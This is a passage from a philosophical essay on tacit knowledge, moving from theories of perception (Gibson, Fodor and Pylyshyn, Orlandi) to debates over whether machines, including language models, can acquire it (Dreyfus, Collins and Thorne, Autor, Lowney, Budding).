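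Optic flow also contains information about time. An object of width *S* at distance *Z* has a visual angle θ of about *S*/*Z*, in radians. If it approaches at speed *v*, the angle grows at a rate of *Sv*/*Z*². Dividing the first by the second cancels the width:

time to contact = θ ÷ (rate of growth of θ) = *Z*/*v*

A car 1.8 metres wide, 60 metres away and approaching at 20 metres per second has a visual angle of 0.03 radians, which is growing by 0.01 radians per second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives 3 seconds, the same arrival time as dividing the distance by the speed. A toy car a tenth as wide, a tenth as far away and moving at a tenth of the speed gives the same two angles and the same 3 seconds. A person can't tell from the image whether the car is real or a toy, but may not need to know that to decide when to jump.

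To catch a fly ball, a fielder can use a simpler method than predicting its path, which would require knowing the ball's speed and angle and the effect of gravity. Suppose a ball leaves the bat at 15 metres per second horizontally and 20 metres per second vertically. Ignoring air resistance and taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared, it lands 60 metres away after 4 seconds. The table gives the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from a fielder who stands still.

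| Fielder's distance from the bat | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres (too close) | 0.43 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 60 metres (right place) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 70 metres (too far) | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The ratio rises steadily only for a fielder in the right place, so a fielder can run back when the rise speeds up and forward when it slows down. If they keep the rise steady until the ball comes down to eye level, they must be next to the ball, because from anywhere else the ratio would have fallen to zero. This holds even if wind or drag bends the path. In the 1990s Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed fielders and found that they ran in roughly this way, often arriving at the same moment as the ball instead of waiting for it. Hardly any fielder could state the rule, and following it does not require knowing where the ball will land.

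### Whether pickup needs inference

These examples show that changing light can contain more usable information than a still image, but using that information can still require assumptions. Dividing an object's visual angle by that angle's rate of growth gives the time to contact only if the object keeps its size and speed. A balloon being inflated in place gives the same kind of signal as one about to hit the viewer.

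Ullman's *Against Direct Perception* contrasts Gibson's theory with the idea that mental processes are computations over internal representations. In his work on motion, Ullman had proved that three views of four points, not all in one plane, are enough to recover their arrangement in depth, apart from a mirror reversal, if the points move as a rigid body. The information is therefore available to a moving observer, as Gibson said, but extracting it takes a procedure that works only for rigid objects.

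Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, objected that Gibson's theory was empty unless he limited what a viewer could pick up. Since all shoes share the property of being shoes, one could otherwise say that people recognise a shoe by picking up that property, but this explains nothing. It would be just as empty to say that the art expert Bernard Berenson recognised genuine Leonardos by picking up the property of having been painted by Leonardo.

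To work out what the eye responds to, Fodor and Pylyshyn considered cases in which an object and the light it normally reflects are separated. A hologram reproduces the light without the object, and people still see the object. Switching off the lamp removes the light but leaves the object, and people see nothing. The eye therefore detects properties of light, and some further process must get the viewer from those properties to the object. Gibson said that the light contains information about the object, but he meant only that the two are correlated, and an animal can't use a correlation unless it is equipped to do so. A bird flies into a window even though the light reaching it would be enough for a person to see the glass. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this difference by saying that people know more about windows.

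They added that the stimulus behind a perception often fits several scenes. In Warren's experiment on speech, a recorded cough replaced the "t" in "determine", and listeners heard the whole word with a cough in the background. If the same cough replaces the "c" in "escape", they hear a "k". Slowing the tape down reveals the gap, but a theory still has to explain what people heard at normal speed.

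Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded Gibson's point that seeing motion need not involve remembering one snapshot and comparing it with the next. Many of their colleagues assumed that it did. A speedometer registers speed without remembering where the car was, and the visual system might register the growth of an angle in the same way. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought only experiments could settle how long a change can last and still be detected this way.

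The Gibsonians' reply, by Turvey, Shaw and colleagues, concentrated on laws of nature. Fodor and Pylyshyn had accepted that people could see affordances directly if laws connected them with patterns in the light, but denied that such laws existed. Whether they exist seems to depend on the property. Geometry connects an approaching surface with an expanding image, so the Gibsonian account of braking works well. No comparable law connects being edible with any pattern of light, since poisonous berries can look just like safe ones.

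Illusions are also a problem for Gibson, because it is hard to see how people could directly perceive something that isn't true. Favela defends direct perception by arguing that the problem goes away when we consider a creature's whole engagement with its surroundings rather than a single glance. This argument works for illusions that disappear when the viewer moves, but less well for the hollow mask, which still looks like an ordinary face as the viewer walks past.

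### Whether belief can change what people see

A separate argument concerns whether beliefs affect vision. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines are the same length, but one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has fins that splay outwards. The line with the splayed fins looks longer even to someone who has measured both lines and believes they are equal, so knowledge that the person can state does not change what they see.

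The illusion does not support Gibson's view. Gregory thought that perception was full of knowledge but that it largely ignored belief, and Pylyshyn attacked Gibson while also defending the view that vision is sealed off from belief. If vision draws inferences, the illusion suggests only that it does not draw them from everything the viewer believes.

Many psychologists have reported that beliefs, desires and moods change what people see. Firestone and Scholl, in *Cognition does not affect perception*, counted more than 175 such papers since 1995 and argued that none of them makes a convincing case. One study found that people who recalled an unethical act rated the room they were in as darker. Firestone and Scholl repeated it but had people rate the room by choosing a matching grey patch instead of a number. If the world really looked darker, the patches would look darker too, and the effect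 should cancel out. The effect remained, so it could not have been a change in how things looked.

Firestone and Scholl found other explanations for other results:

- People wearing heavy backpacks had judged hills to be steeper. Durgin and colleagues told some wearers that the backpack held monitoring equipment, and the effect vanished. It seems that people had guessed what the experimenters expected.
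- A black man's face had looked darker than a white man's although the two pictures had the same average brightness. When Firestone and Scholl blurred the pictures until most people thought both men were of the same race, the first still looked darker. Shading alone could therefore produce the difference.
- People had been better at identifying briefly flashed words if the words were about morality. The same happened with words about clothing, probably because related words bring one another to mind.

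Firestone and Scholl were also sceptical about the banana experiment. They predicted that readers would not see any yellow in a grey picture of a banana, though readers should be able to see some if the effect is as large as reported.

The journal published 34 commentaries on *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016). Balcetis and Cole complained of a double standard, saying that one study that Firestone and Scholl relied on had never repeated the comparison between valuable and worthless objects that it was supposed to explain away. They also argued that a cover story about a backpack replaces people's old expectations with new ones. In their own work, people had to stand at a set distance from either chocolate or dog faeces. If chocolate looks closer, people should stand farther away from it, a prediction few would guess.

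Beck and Clevenger challenged Firestone and Scholl's reason for setting attention aside. Firestone and Scholl had compared many effects of attention to moving one's eyes or turning off the lights, which change what goes into vision but not how vision works. But when people search a film for vehicles, cells throughout the visual cortex, including its first stage, become tuned more towards vehicles, which is hard to describe as a change of input.

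Block described a case in which thought plainly adds something to what people see. Twelve dots appear briefly in a grid of 25 squares, and later twelve others appear in different squares. People must find the one square that stayed empty. If the gap between the two sets is longer than about a second and a half, people can form a mental image of the first dots and lay it over the second set, and they remember more than 90% of the first dots for up to five seconds. But Block pointed out that one could still treat perception and thought as separate by not counting slow, deliberate imagery as perception.

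Researchers on both sides of the older dispute also opposed the idea that vision is sealed off from the rest of the mind. Anthony Chemero, who works in Gibson's tradition, and Karl Friston, a leading theorist of predictive processing, both co-wrote *Perception, As You Make It* (Vinson, Abney and colleagues, 2017).

Firestone and Scholl are most persuasive about the experiments on moods, morals and backpacks, and less so about those with two-tone images. They accept that seeing something can make vision more sensitive to its contours, but do not count this as an effect of thought. That explanation fits the finding that rotating a two-tone image weakens the benefit. But the viewer is still using something learned earlier to see the image, whether or not it is a belief.

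### Constraints without knowledge

If vision ignores belief but still settles on one scene, it may have built-in constraints. In *Cognitive Impenetrability of Vision*, Pylyshyn held that early vision works as if certain things were generally true of the world, without using anything the viewer knows. The philosopher Nico Orlandi goes further and denies that such constraints are knowledge. In *The innocent eye* (2014), Orlandi defends the view that the world looks as it does mainly because of how it is, while keeping some insights from the opposing tradition.

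In *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, Orlandi points to a gap in the Bayesian account of how we see a shaded disc. The account compares two hypotheses, a bump and a dent, but if the image is really ambiguous, there should be infinitely many. The assumption that light comes from overhead cannot reduce them to two, so the light reaching the eye must do so. Orlandi then asks why that light could not reduce them to one.

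Orlandi's evidence comes from measurements of many photographs of natural scenes. A grey spot looks darker on a light background than on a dark one, even if both spots send the same amount of light to the eye. In natural scenes, light surroundings usually go with light objects, so if a spot on a light background sends no more light to the eye than one on a dark background, it is probably a darker surface in stronger light. People see the most common cause of the pattern. Orlandi concludes that the regularity in the world explains this, and that we need not suppose viewers know about it.

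But a regularity in the world can affect what someone sees only if something in that person is sensitive to it. The touch training by Adams and colleagues changed the viewers, not the images or the world outside the laboratory. Orlandi can accept this, and would call what changed a *bias*, meaning a tendency to respond in one way rather than another. Cells in the retinas of salamanders and rabbits also behave as Bayesian models predict, though nobody thinks they reason. On Orlandi's account, a genuine representation can guide behaviour when the thing it stands for is absent, as a satellite navigation device guides a driver towards a street they cannot yet see. A bias only affects how the system responds to what is in front of it.

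### Facts and names

Experiments can address some of this dispute. Researchers can measure how reliably patterns of light correspond to their causes in ordinary surroundings, and test whether people use those patterns to steer, brake and catch. They can also test whether changing someone's beliefs changes what they see when the image, the instructions and the person's attention stay the same, whether a bias is inborn, and how far the effects of retraining spread. The evidence so far favours Gibson on skilled movement and Helmholtz's successors on ambiguous images, and these findings are compatible.

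Other disagreements are about the definition of perception. Norman (2002) points out that defining it as conscious awareness of things leaves out most of the visual processing that guides action, whereas a broader definition includes any effect of the senses on behaviour. Under the narrow definition, the people who flicked at targets on the hollow mask misperceived them. Under the broad one, they also perceived the targets correctly, because vision guided their flicks accurately.

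All but the strictest Gibsonians agree that viewers bring something to ambiguous images that the images do not supply, but they disagree about whether it counts as knowledge. A retrainable bias towards assuming that light comes from above is tacit knowledge by Evans's standard, but not by Thornton's, because it has no connection with the person's reasons. *Gibsonian representations and connectionist symbol-processing* suggests that neural networks could offer common ground, because they allow a state to stand for something without being a sentence in an inner language. A network trained on shaded discs might come to favour overhead light without storing any statement about it. Orlandi and Evans could agree on every weight in that network and still disagree about whether it has knowledge.

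## The view that tacit knowledge needs a body and a community

Some critics of artificial intelligence think machines lack people's tacit knowledge, and that this limits both what machines can do and how we should describe it. Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017), an American philosopher, thought machines lack this knowledge because they have neither a human body nor human concerns. Harry Collins thinks they lack it because they have not grown up in a society.

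### How people notice what matters

Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at the horse's age and past results, its jockey and its competitors. Other facts can matter too, and the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey's mother may have died the day before. Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), takes the example of the jockey's mother from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A good gambler who reads about her death sees at once that it could affect the race, but ignores the news that the jockey's second cousin has become a dogcatcher in another city. A computer could store both facts, but it would struggle to pick out the relevant one. Nobody would think to list the effects of grief under horse racing, and a search for everything to do with jockeys, men and horses would return irrelevant facts, such as facts about centaurs.

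Dreyfus's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any fact may be relevant in some situation, and whether it is depends on what someone is trying to do. The weight of a chess piece does not matter to a player, but it may matter to a manufacturer.
2. A machine that takes in facts one at a time must either check every fact for relevance, which it could never finish doing, or exclude some in advance, which means it will sometimes miss one that matters.
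3. Rules about relevance do not solve this, because the machine would need further rules for applying them. This is Ryle's regress again.
4. People avoid the problem because their bodily skills and concerns organise a situation before they examine it. Someone who has fallen among thugs sees the bulge in a pocket as a threat, without first seeing a bulge and then working out what it means.
5. Nobody can give a machine these skills and concerns as a list of facts. A concern written down as a goal is one more fact whose relevance the machine has to work out, and a skill applies to situations that no list foresees.
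6. A machine that has only listed facts and rules therefore cannot perceive what is relevant as people do.

Dreyfus drew much of the support for his claims about the body from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961). To feel silk, a person has to learn to move their hand in a certain way and to expect certain sensations. Until they do, they feel only a confused jumble. Once they have the skill, they can use it in new ways, and recognise a rough surface with a hand, a foot or even a glance. They adjust until they are coping well with what they perceive, which Merleau-Ponty called *maximum grasp*, and they don't need a list of features to know whether they have perceived it properly. What counts as coping well depends on what they are doing.

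Dreyfus thought the body gave people three abilities that computer programs lacked: they could anticipate what was coming without expecting anything exact, use their sense of the whole to determine what each detail meant, and transfer both abilities from one sense or limb to another. For example, someone who reaches for water and drinks milk by mistake tastes neither for a moment. They then guess that it is milk rather than petrol because they are in the middle of a meal.

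Dreyfus was wrong to conclude from this that recognising complex patterns takes a body. One of his main examples was a machine that could take dictation. He thought further progress on it was unlikely because people hear the same sound waves as different vowels or consonants depending on the meaning they expect. Phones now take dictation from almost anyone. They have no bodily skills, but they use the surrounding words to decide between similar sounds, much as Dreyfus said people do. His argument is much stronger against machines that follow written rules, which were his main target. He also saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body, if its components were enough like a person's.

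### Writing down common sense

The American philosopher John Searle came to a similar view by thinking about language. The verb "cut" means the same in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", but someone who used a lawnmower on the cake would have misunderstood the request. A further instruction about lawnmowers would help only someone who already knew how to interpret it. Searle concluded that people's beliefs and intentions can function only with what he called the *Background*, a set of abilities, habits and ways of dealing with things that are not themselves beliefs. If he was right, the Background contains no statements that anyone could extract to make it explicit.

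Many AI researchers thought instead that common sense was a large store of facts. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, recount in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) that Marvin Minsky of MIT had hoped a few hundred thousand would be enough. The most ambitious attempt to write the facts down was Cyc, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in 1984. His team entered everyday knowledge by hand as logical statements, for instance that people stop buying things once they are dead. Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading. Decades later it contained millions of statements and had some commercial uses, but it had not become the general source of common sense he wanted. Language models now handle everyday questions far better than Cyc, although nobody wrote out such statements for them.

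Cyc failed, as Dreyfus's argument would lead one to expect, although its failure does not prove that no list could ever be long enough. Few researchers now try to build common sense by hand. The success of language models is harder to explain on Dreyfus's view, because they also lack bodies.

### What is left of the argument when machines learn

Much of Dreyfus's argument does not apply to neural networks, because nobody has to list facts for them. Dreyfus and his brother saw this early and welcomed it. They suggested that a child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years learns how typical ones behave without forming a theory of them, and that networks might show how people can act intelligently without a theory of the world.

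They now worried about generalisation. A network that has learned from examples should respond in the same way to new inputs of the same type, but the examples do not determine what the type is. The sequence 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8, if each number is twice the last, or with 7, if the gaps grow by one. Similarly, the classifier that recognised horses by their watermark had generalised to other images with the watermark, rather than to other images of horses. Dreyfus and Dreyfus accepted that a designer can restrict a network to sensible generalisations, but objected that the network then relies on the designer's good sense, which will not help it in a context the designer did not foresee. They argued that to share people's sense of what is reasonable, a network would have to share their needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that can move and get hurt.

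A learner may still be able to go on from examples as people do without having human needs, even though the examples alone do not determine how to go on. People's concerns affect what they write, photograph and bother to record, and a learner may be able to pick up the pattern from that. Someone without children can learn what worries parents by listening to them. A current language model told about the jockey's mother and his second cousin could almost certainly identify which mattered to the bet. Dreyfus could say that the model is only relying on gamblers' concerns and does not care who wins. That seems right, but his original claim was that a machine without concerns would fail to notice the relevant fact.

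In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, Fjelland (2020) tried to defend Dreyfus's conclusion after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Go experts can often say no more about a position than that it has "good shape". AlphaGo learned to judge positions from 150,000 games between competent players and then by playing against earlier versions of itself. Fjelland grants that it handles tacit knowledge, but only in an idealised world like that of mathematical physics. He argues that computers are not in the human world because they do not grow up, belong to a culture or act.

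Some of his evidence is badly out of date. He asked a chatbot called Mitsuku whose hand he would be holding if they shook hands. It answered correctly and called the question dumb, but could not explain why, which he thought any child could do. Today's models can easily explain it.

Fjelland also argues that computers cannot learn about causes because they cannot intervene in the world. Correlations do not distinguish a cause from its effect, so somebody has to change one thing and see whether the other changes. His example is John Snow, a physician who investigated cholera in London around 1850. Snow found 315 deaths per 10,000 households among the customers of one water company and 37 among those of another, and had a suspect pump sealed. But the learner need not be the one who intervenes. Everyone who has read about Snow since then has learned, without intervening themselves, that dirty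 water spreads cholera.

Fjelland also borrows a story from the writer Theodore Roszak about a skilled psychiatrist whose patients keep getting worse whatever he does. The story makes sense only when the reader learns that his office is in the Buchenwald concentration camp. Fjelland takes this to show that understanding people requires sharing their world. However, a human reader who has not been told where the office is will be just as baffled as a machine. Few readers have ever been in a camp, yet they understand the story once they read where the office is.

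### Physicists who ignored a paper

Having a human body is not enough to see what an expert sees. In *Knowing your robot*, Héder (2026) retells Polanyi's story of a radiology class in which the professor could not say explicitly what to look for in a lung X-ray and spoke in terms that seemed vague. The students learned by having things pointed out to them. Once they could find the right features in new X-rays, other radiologists accepted them as experts. Héder thinks robots can perform skills such as riding a bicycle. Joining a profession in this way may be harder for them.

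In *Embedded or embodied* (Collins, 1996), a review of a later edition of Dreyfus's book, Collins accepted Dreyfus's arguments and predictions but found three essential faults in the book. He thinks the decisive tacit knowledge is collective, and that people acquire it through socialisation, by living and talking with those who already have it.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, illustrate this with an experiment Collins had run with physicists who study gravitational waves. The usual detectors send laser light down long tubes with the air removed. Collins sent the physicists a paper by a university physics professor who argued that such instruments could not detect the waves. One of them praised its text, equations and figures and said the professor knew how to write a scientific paper, but the physicists still chose not to study it.

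Collins put together eight reasons for this. He supplied one himself from his knowledge of the field, which was that the physicists' training had directed their attention elsewhere. The others came from the physicists:

- Something about the paper's style put them off.
- They had never heard of the journal.
- They had never heard of the author.
- They had not come across this article or anything similar by him.
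- He had little record of scientific achievement.
- The journal's authors and citations formed a closed circle.
- It looked like a typical cranky attack on relativity, a cause whose time had passed.

Collins and Thorne describe nearly all of these reasons as tacit, which is a little odd, since the physicists stated most of them when asked. A program could check whether an author has published before and count how often a journal's authors cite one another. But the physicists did not say how they weighed these things, or what makes a style look wrong. They also could not have followed a simple rule against unfamiliar ideas, because science sometimes needs such ideas. One physicist mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. Years earlier, Joe Weber had earned the respect of other physicists in the field, so they gave serious attention to his claim that his detectors were far more sensitive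 than others believed.

According to Collins and Thorne, physicists learn to make these judgements mostly by talking in small groups of experts who trust one another. New ideas start in these groups too, and most never get any further. Those that survive gradually reach print, and what people write about them becomes more uniform. Knowledge of the short lead in the British lasers spread in this way. Language models learn from the writing but take no part in the conversations, so Collins and Thorne expect them to be reliable only on subjects where human writing has settled. They accept that better designs and training help, but they think that when models suddenly seem cleverer at some kind of problem, it is often because people have now written down the solution or developers have put it in by hand.

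### Monty Hall after the apocalypse

They tested this idea with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host hides a car in one of three boxes and goats in the other two. A contestant chooses box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch to box B. The contestant should switch, because the chance that the car is in A is still one in three, which leaves two in three for B.

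In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem with glass doors. It still recommended switching, although the contestant could have seen the car. A year or so later it gave the right answer. Collins and Thorne presume that people had discussed Fraser's version online, or that developers had corrected the mistake. But ChatGPT also answered correctly when Collins kept the doors opaque and had the goats defecate on their way into the boxes. Collins and Thorne call this a puzzle, but it is also evidence against their explanation, since people are unlikely to have written much about that version.

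In the last week of April 2025, the researchers tried another variation. The few survivors of an apocalypse agree to play the Monty Hall game, the contestant picks A, and the host reveals a goat in C. All 20 models in the panel recommended switching to B, including the few that mentioned the apocalypse. The researchers also received 14 replies from people and kept ten of them. All ten raised the possibility that a goat, which gives milk and meat, would now be worth more than a car. A contestant who wants a goat should stay with A, which has a two-in-three chance of containing one, or, as one person suggested, take the goat in C if the rules allow it.

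The comparison was not quite fair, though the difference is striking. The researchers had just explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people, so anyone asked it again with an apocalypse added could guess that the apocalypse mattered. The models apparently got only the question. The researchers also rejected two human replies that gave an answer without an explanation. One was "yes", which someone who had overlooked the apocalypse might say. The 20 models were also not independent, since six were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini.

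Collins and Thorne add that too much settled writing can also mislead a model. When asked how likely a dead cat shut in a box with a nuclear isotope was to be alive the next day, GPT-4o said 50%. It had apparently answered the famous question about Schrödinger's cat, which starts out alive. Many people make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark. They answer "two", though the ark was Noah's.

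Collins and Thorne predict that models will handle the post-apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of their paper's publication, because the puzzle will then be part of what people have written. But models would also be expected to succeed if they had become better at reasoning, so their success could not show which explanation was right. A better test would use a problem that no one had solved in writing.

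### A proof that nobody had written

Mathematics has since provided several. The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who work on Lean and its mathematical library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 of its modules compiled without an error.

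Collins and Thorne had concluded that language models fail when people ask new kinds of questions that nobody has written about. The Riemann hypothesis is arguably not a new question, since mathematicians had been writing about it for more than 160 years. But none of that writing contained a proof, so the model cannot have succeeded by absorbing a solution that people had already agreed on. The thesis is wrong as a general explanation of why models improve.

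A defender of this view could credit Alpöge, who has been through the kind of apprenticeship that Collins has in mind. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he guided Claude for months. That may explain part of this success, but Torres also mentions 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt. The evidence from the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is more mixed. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes how OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, hours after Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his progress on it with Alpöge. Their work followed a programme that other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had started. Recognising a promising line of attack is an example of the judgement that Collins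 thinks people learn from one another.

Collins has a better reply, most of which is already in his paper with Thorne. They describe some sciences as *hypernormal*, meaning that researchers agree so completely about methods and assumptions that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They give molecular biology as an example, and see no reason why machines should not contribute to such fields. Mathematics with checkable proofs is an even clearer case, because once everyone accepts the statement and the rules, a program can decide whether a proof is correct, and nobody has to judge whether its author is a crank. Social judgement therefore matters less here than almost anywhere else, so lacking it hinders a machine less.

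This reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. Collins and Thorne say that hypernormal work needs time and resources rather than creativity, which is hard to believe of a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve since 1859. They are left with the narrower claim that models will struggle where only a community can say what counts as a good answer. Even the Riemann proof depended on a community at one point. Programs could check that the code proved a certain formal statement, but the Lean and Mathlib communities relied on experts to confirm that this statement was the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians also want to understand the proof, which may take them years.

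At about the same time, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human, Alessandro Masullo. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Physicists need to know what to ignore, as they did with the professor's paper, because they have far too much to read. That skill matters less for a machine that can go through 940 pages in an afternoon, at least in a subject where close reading is enough to find the mistake, but checking a paper about detectors may require building a detector. To test Collins's narrower claim, researchers could give models new papers from inside and outside the mainstream of such a field, before anyone has written about them, and compare the models' choices with those of its experts.

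Collins and Thorne do not think the barrier is permanent. They can imagine putting a language model among gravitational-wave physicists so that it picks up their understanding from conversation, as Collins did over 45 years. Like Collins, it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics before specialising. Hearing a great deal of speech would not make up for this, because particular groups socialise people in a particular order. Collins and Thorne also think it would be dangerous to let models learn continually from uncontrolled conversation, since scientists keep their knowledge reliable partly by controlling who takes part. But if a machine can acquire collective tacit knowledge through the right upbringing, it does not have to be human to meet the practice standard. Collins and Thorne also hope to learn about human socialisation by experimenting on a model's upbringing in ways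 that would be unethical with people.

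## The view that learning from examples is how tacit knowledge is acquired

Dreyfus and Collins argued about what a learner must have before it can acquire tacit knowledge. Other researchers start with how people acquire it. Polanyi's radiology students learned by having things pointed out to them in X-rays, and Adams and colleagues used touch to correct adults' assumption about light. Neither group learned by following rules. If examples and corrections are enough for people, they may be enough for a neural network, because its training consists of little else.

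One gap in the argument is that people don't start from nothing. They may learn from examples only because they are born ready to learn about faces or solid objects. But the argument's defenders need only show that a network can end up with the knowledge, even if it learns differently from people or more slowly.

### Polanyi's paradox

For most of the history of computing, a programmer had to understand every step of a task before a computer could do it. Programmers could do this for payrolls and alphabetical lists. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor pointed out that they couldn't do it for many other tasks, because people perform them without knowing the rules they follow, as when they crack an egg on the edge of a bowl or name a bird they have only glimpsed. Autor called this constraint *Polanyi's paradox* and thought it helped explain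 why computers had replaced many clerks but few cleaners or managers. In the United States, sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60% of employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012.

Engineers can sometimes avoid the paradox by simplifying the surroundings. In some warehouses, robots carry whole shelves across a level floor to people, who pick out the goods. Machine learning deals with the paradox more directly, by replacing written rules with examples. Suppose a programmer defines a chair as something with legs, arms, a seat and a back. Many chairs lack one of these, but if the programmer makes the back optional, some tables count as chairs. In machine learning, people label a large number of photographs instead, and the training program finds which features make the label "chair" more likely. The labellers use their own tacit knowledge of chairs, which passes into the data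 without anyone putting it into words. An essay in Communications of the ACM defends giving machines whatever knowledge people can state, but accepts that stated knowledge is not enough where people have no conscious theory of what they do.

Autor was cautious about how much machines could learn from examples. A chair is something people make for sitting on, and he doubted that a program could learn about purposes from pictures. A traffic cone looks a bit like a chair, but a person who considers human anatomy can tell that it is not suitable for sitting on. He also reported that some researchers expected machine learning to be right on average while missing the most important exceptions. The first doubt now looks wrong, since current multimodal models can produce an explanation of why a traffic cone is a bad seat. He was right, though, that programmers cannot find out from a trained program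 why it does what it does, and this includes programs trained on tasks that the programmers could not describe themselves.

### Clues and hidden layers

In *The Rise of the Machine* (2026), the philosopher Charles Lowney argues that networks have much the same structure as tacit knowing, as Polanyi described it. His example is a huge portrait of Ida B. Wells, the American journalist and civil rights campaigner, made up of small photographs of other women. Viewers who attend to the small photographs lose sight of Wells. To see her, they have to rely on the photographs without attending to them. Similarly, a network's input units carry separate pieces of information that mean little until later layers combine them.

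Lowney compares training a neural network with human practice. A martial arts student may follow instructions for months before learning to put the power of the hips into a punch. A network also improves gradually, though without step-by-step instructions. In this comparison, the layers between the network's input and output, called *hidden layers*, correspond to the clues that people rely on but cannot specify.

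This leads him to disagree with Collins, who thinks a robot cyclist would show that the knowledge needed for cycling can be made explicit. Lowney replies that a machine's parts do not explain its skill. No one could tell from a complete physical description of a steam engine whether it was working or broken, because that depends on what the engine is for. The reply has some force against Collins, but Lowney accepts that it applies even to a sieve, so it can't distinguish a network with tacit knowledge from a device that merely sorts things.

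The comparison with Polanyi also fails in an important respect, because nothing in a network corresponds to turning one's attention from the whole to the clues. When someone repeats the word "table" and listens to the sound, the meaning fades. But an engineer can record the activity of every hidden unit while a network classifies a photograph without changing the classification. Lowney himself thinks that present machines only mimic tacit knowing, because they do not "dwell in" their clues the way a blindfolded person feels the ground through a stick. He leaves open whether some future machine might.

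### Davies's three conditions

Evans and Davies's account does not refer to experience, so it is easier to apply to machines. In 1990 Davies set out three conditions that a network must meet to have tacit knowledge of a rule. Budding explains them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with either "Paris" or "Berlin".

- **Semantic description.** The inputs and outputs must stand for something. Here they are sentences about places and the names of cities, so an observer can tell that "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and "The Eiffel Tower is the main attraction in" concern the same fact.
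- **Causal systematicity.** A single mechanism must produce the answer "Paris" for all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower, and another must produce "Berlin" for those about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each sentence separately would fail this condition even if it never gave a wrong answer.
- **Syntactic structure.** All the inputs about the Eiffel Tower must share some physical property that brings the right mechanism into play. For example, the same unit might switch on whenever the tower comes up. Davies's use of "syntactic" has little to do with grammar.

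Davies thought that networks fail the third condition and therefore the second. A network represents a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern varies with the context. The word "coffee" produces one pattern in "drinking coffee" and a slightly different one in "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no property, nothing ensures that the network will process them by the same mechanism.

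Budding replies that the patterns need only be similar. A language model begins by turning each word into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and training gives similar lists to words that people use in similar ways. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and "coffee" was (0.9, 0.1) in one sentence and (0.8, 0.2) in another, while "tower" was (0.1, 0.9). A unit that subtracts the second number from the first and switches on if the result is positive would switch on for both "coffee" patterns, even though they share no numbers, but not for "tower".

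So Davies's third condition seems too strict, although similarity can't fully replace it. For example, Las Vegas has a half-size copy of the Eiffel Tower. A sentence about the copy may produce a pattern very similar to that of a sentence about the original, but it needs a different answer. The network has to separate even similar patterns when they need different answers, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

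### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding's evidence for causal systematicity comes from experiments that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, particularly those on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted the model's internal activity until it stopped giving the right answer, then restored the activity bit by bit to see which parts brought the answer back. These parts included modules in the middle layers that seem to work like a lookup table, taking in a pattern that represents the tower and producing one that carries facts about it.

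The researchers then changed the weights in one of these modules so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model's answers to paraphrases of the edited sentence usually changed too, while its answers about other subjects mostly stayed the same. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model wrote that people walking to it would pass the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, only the sentence used for the edit should have changed.

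This is good evidence that the model does more than store sentences, but weaker evidence about how it had stored the original fact. Evans proposed looking at what a speaker loses, whereas an edit adds something. A strong new signal for Berlin might override what the model had learned about Paris, even if the model had learned it as a list. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits in the places the first experiment had identified. Budding takes this as a reason for caution and suggests that a single fact may be spread over several layers. The experiment that restored activity is less open to the objection because it adds nothing new to the model, but it mainly shows where information passes on its way to an answer.

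It is also a little odd to call this knowledge tacit. GPT-J could state that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the researchers tested it by having it do so, but nobody could directly read how the network stored the fact. A person who recognises a face, by contrast, cannot say what they recognise it by. Budding's argument shows that a network can meet the structure standard for a fact that people and models can both put into words. To show the same for perception, researchers would have to find and alter whatever a network uses to recognise a face or a tumour.

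Budding sets aside whether such a structure counts as knowledge in any fuller sense. The answer about the Brandenburg Gate suggests that the model could use the edited fact in more than one way, which makes it somewhat less like Evans's rat, whose "belief" about a food only made it avoid that food. But the same structure could exist in a system that had no idea what a tower was, so finding it does not settle whether the model understands.

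### Distinctions that no expert had made

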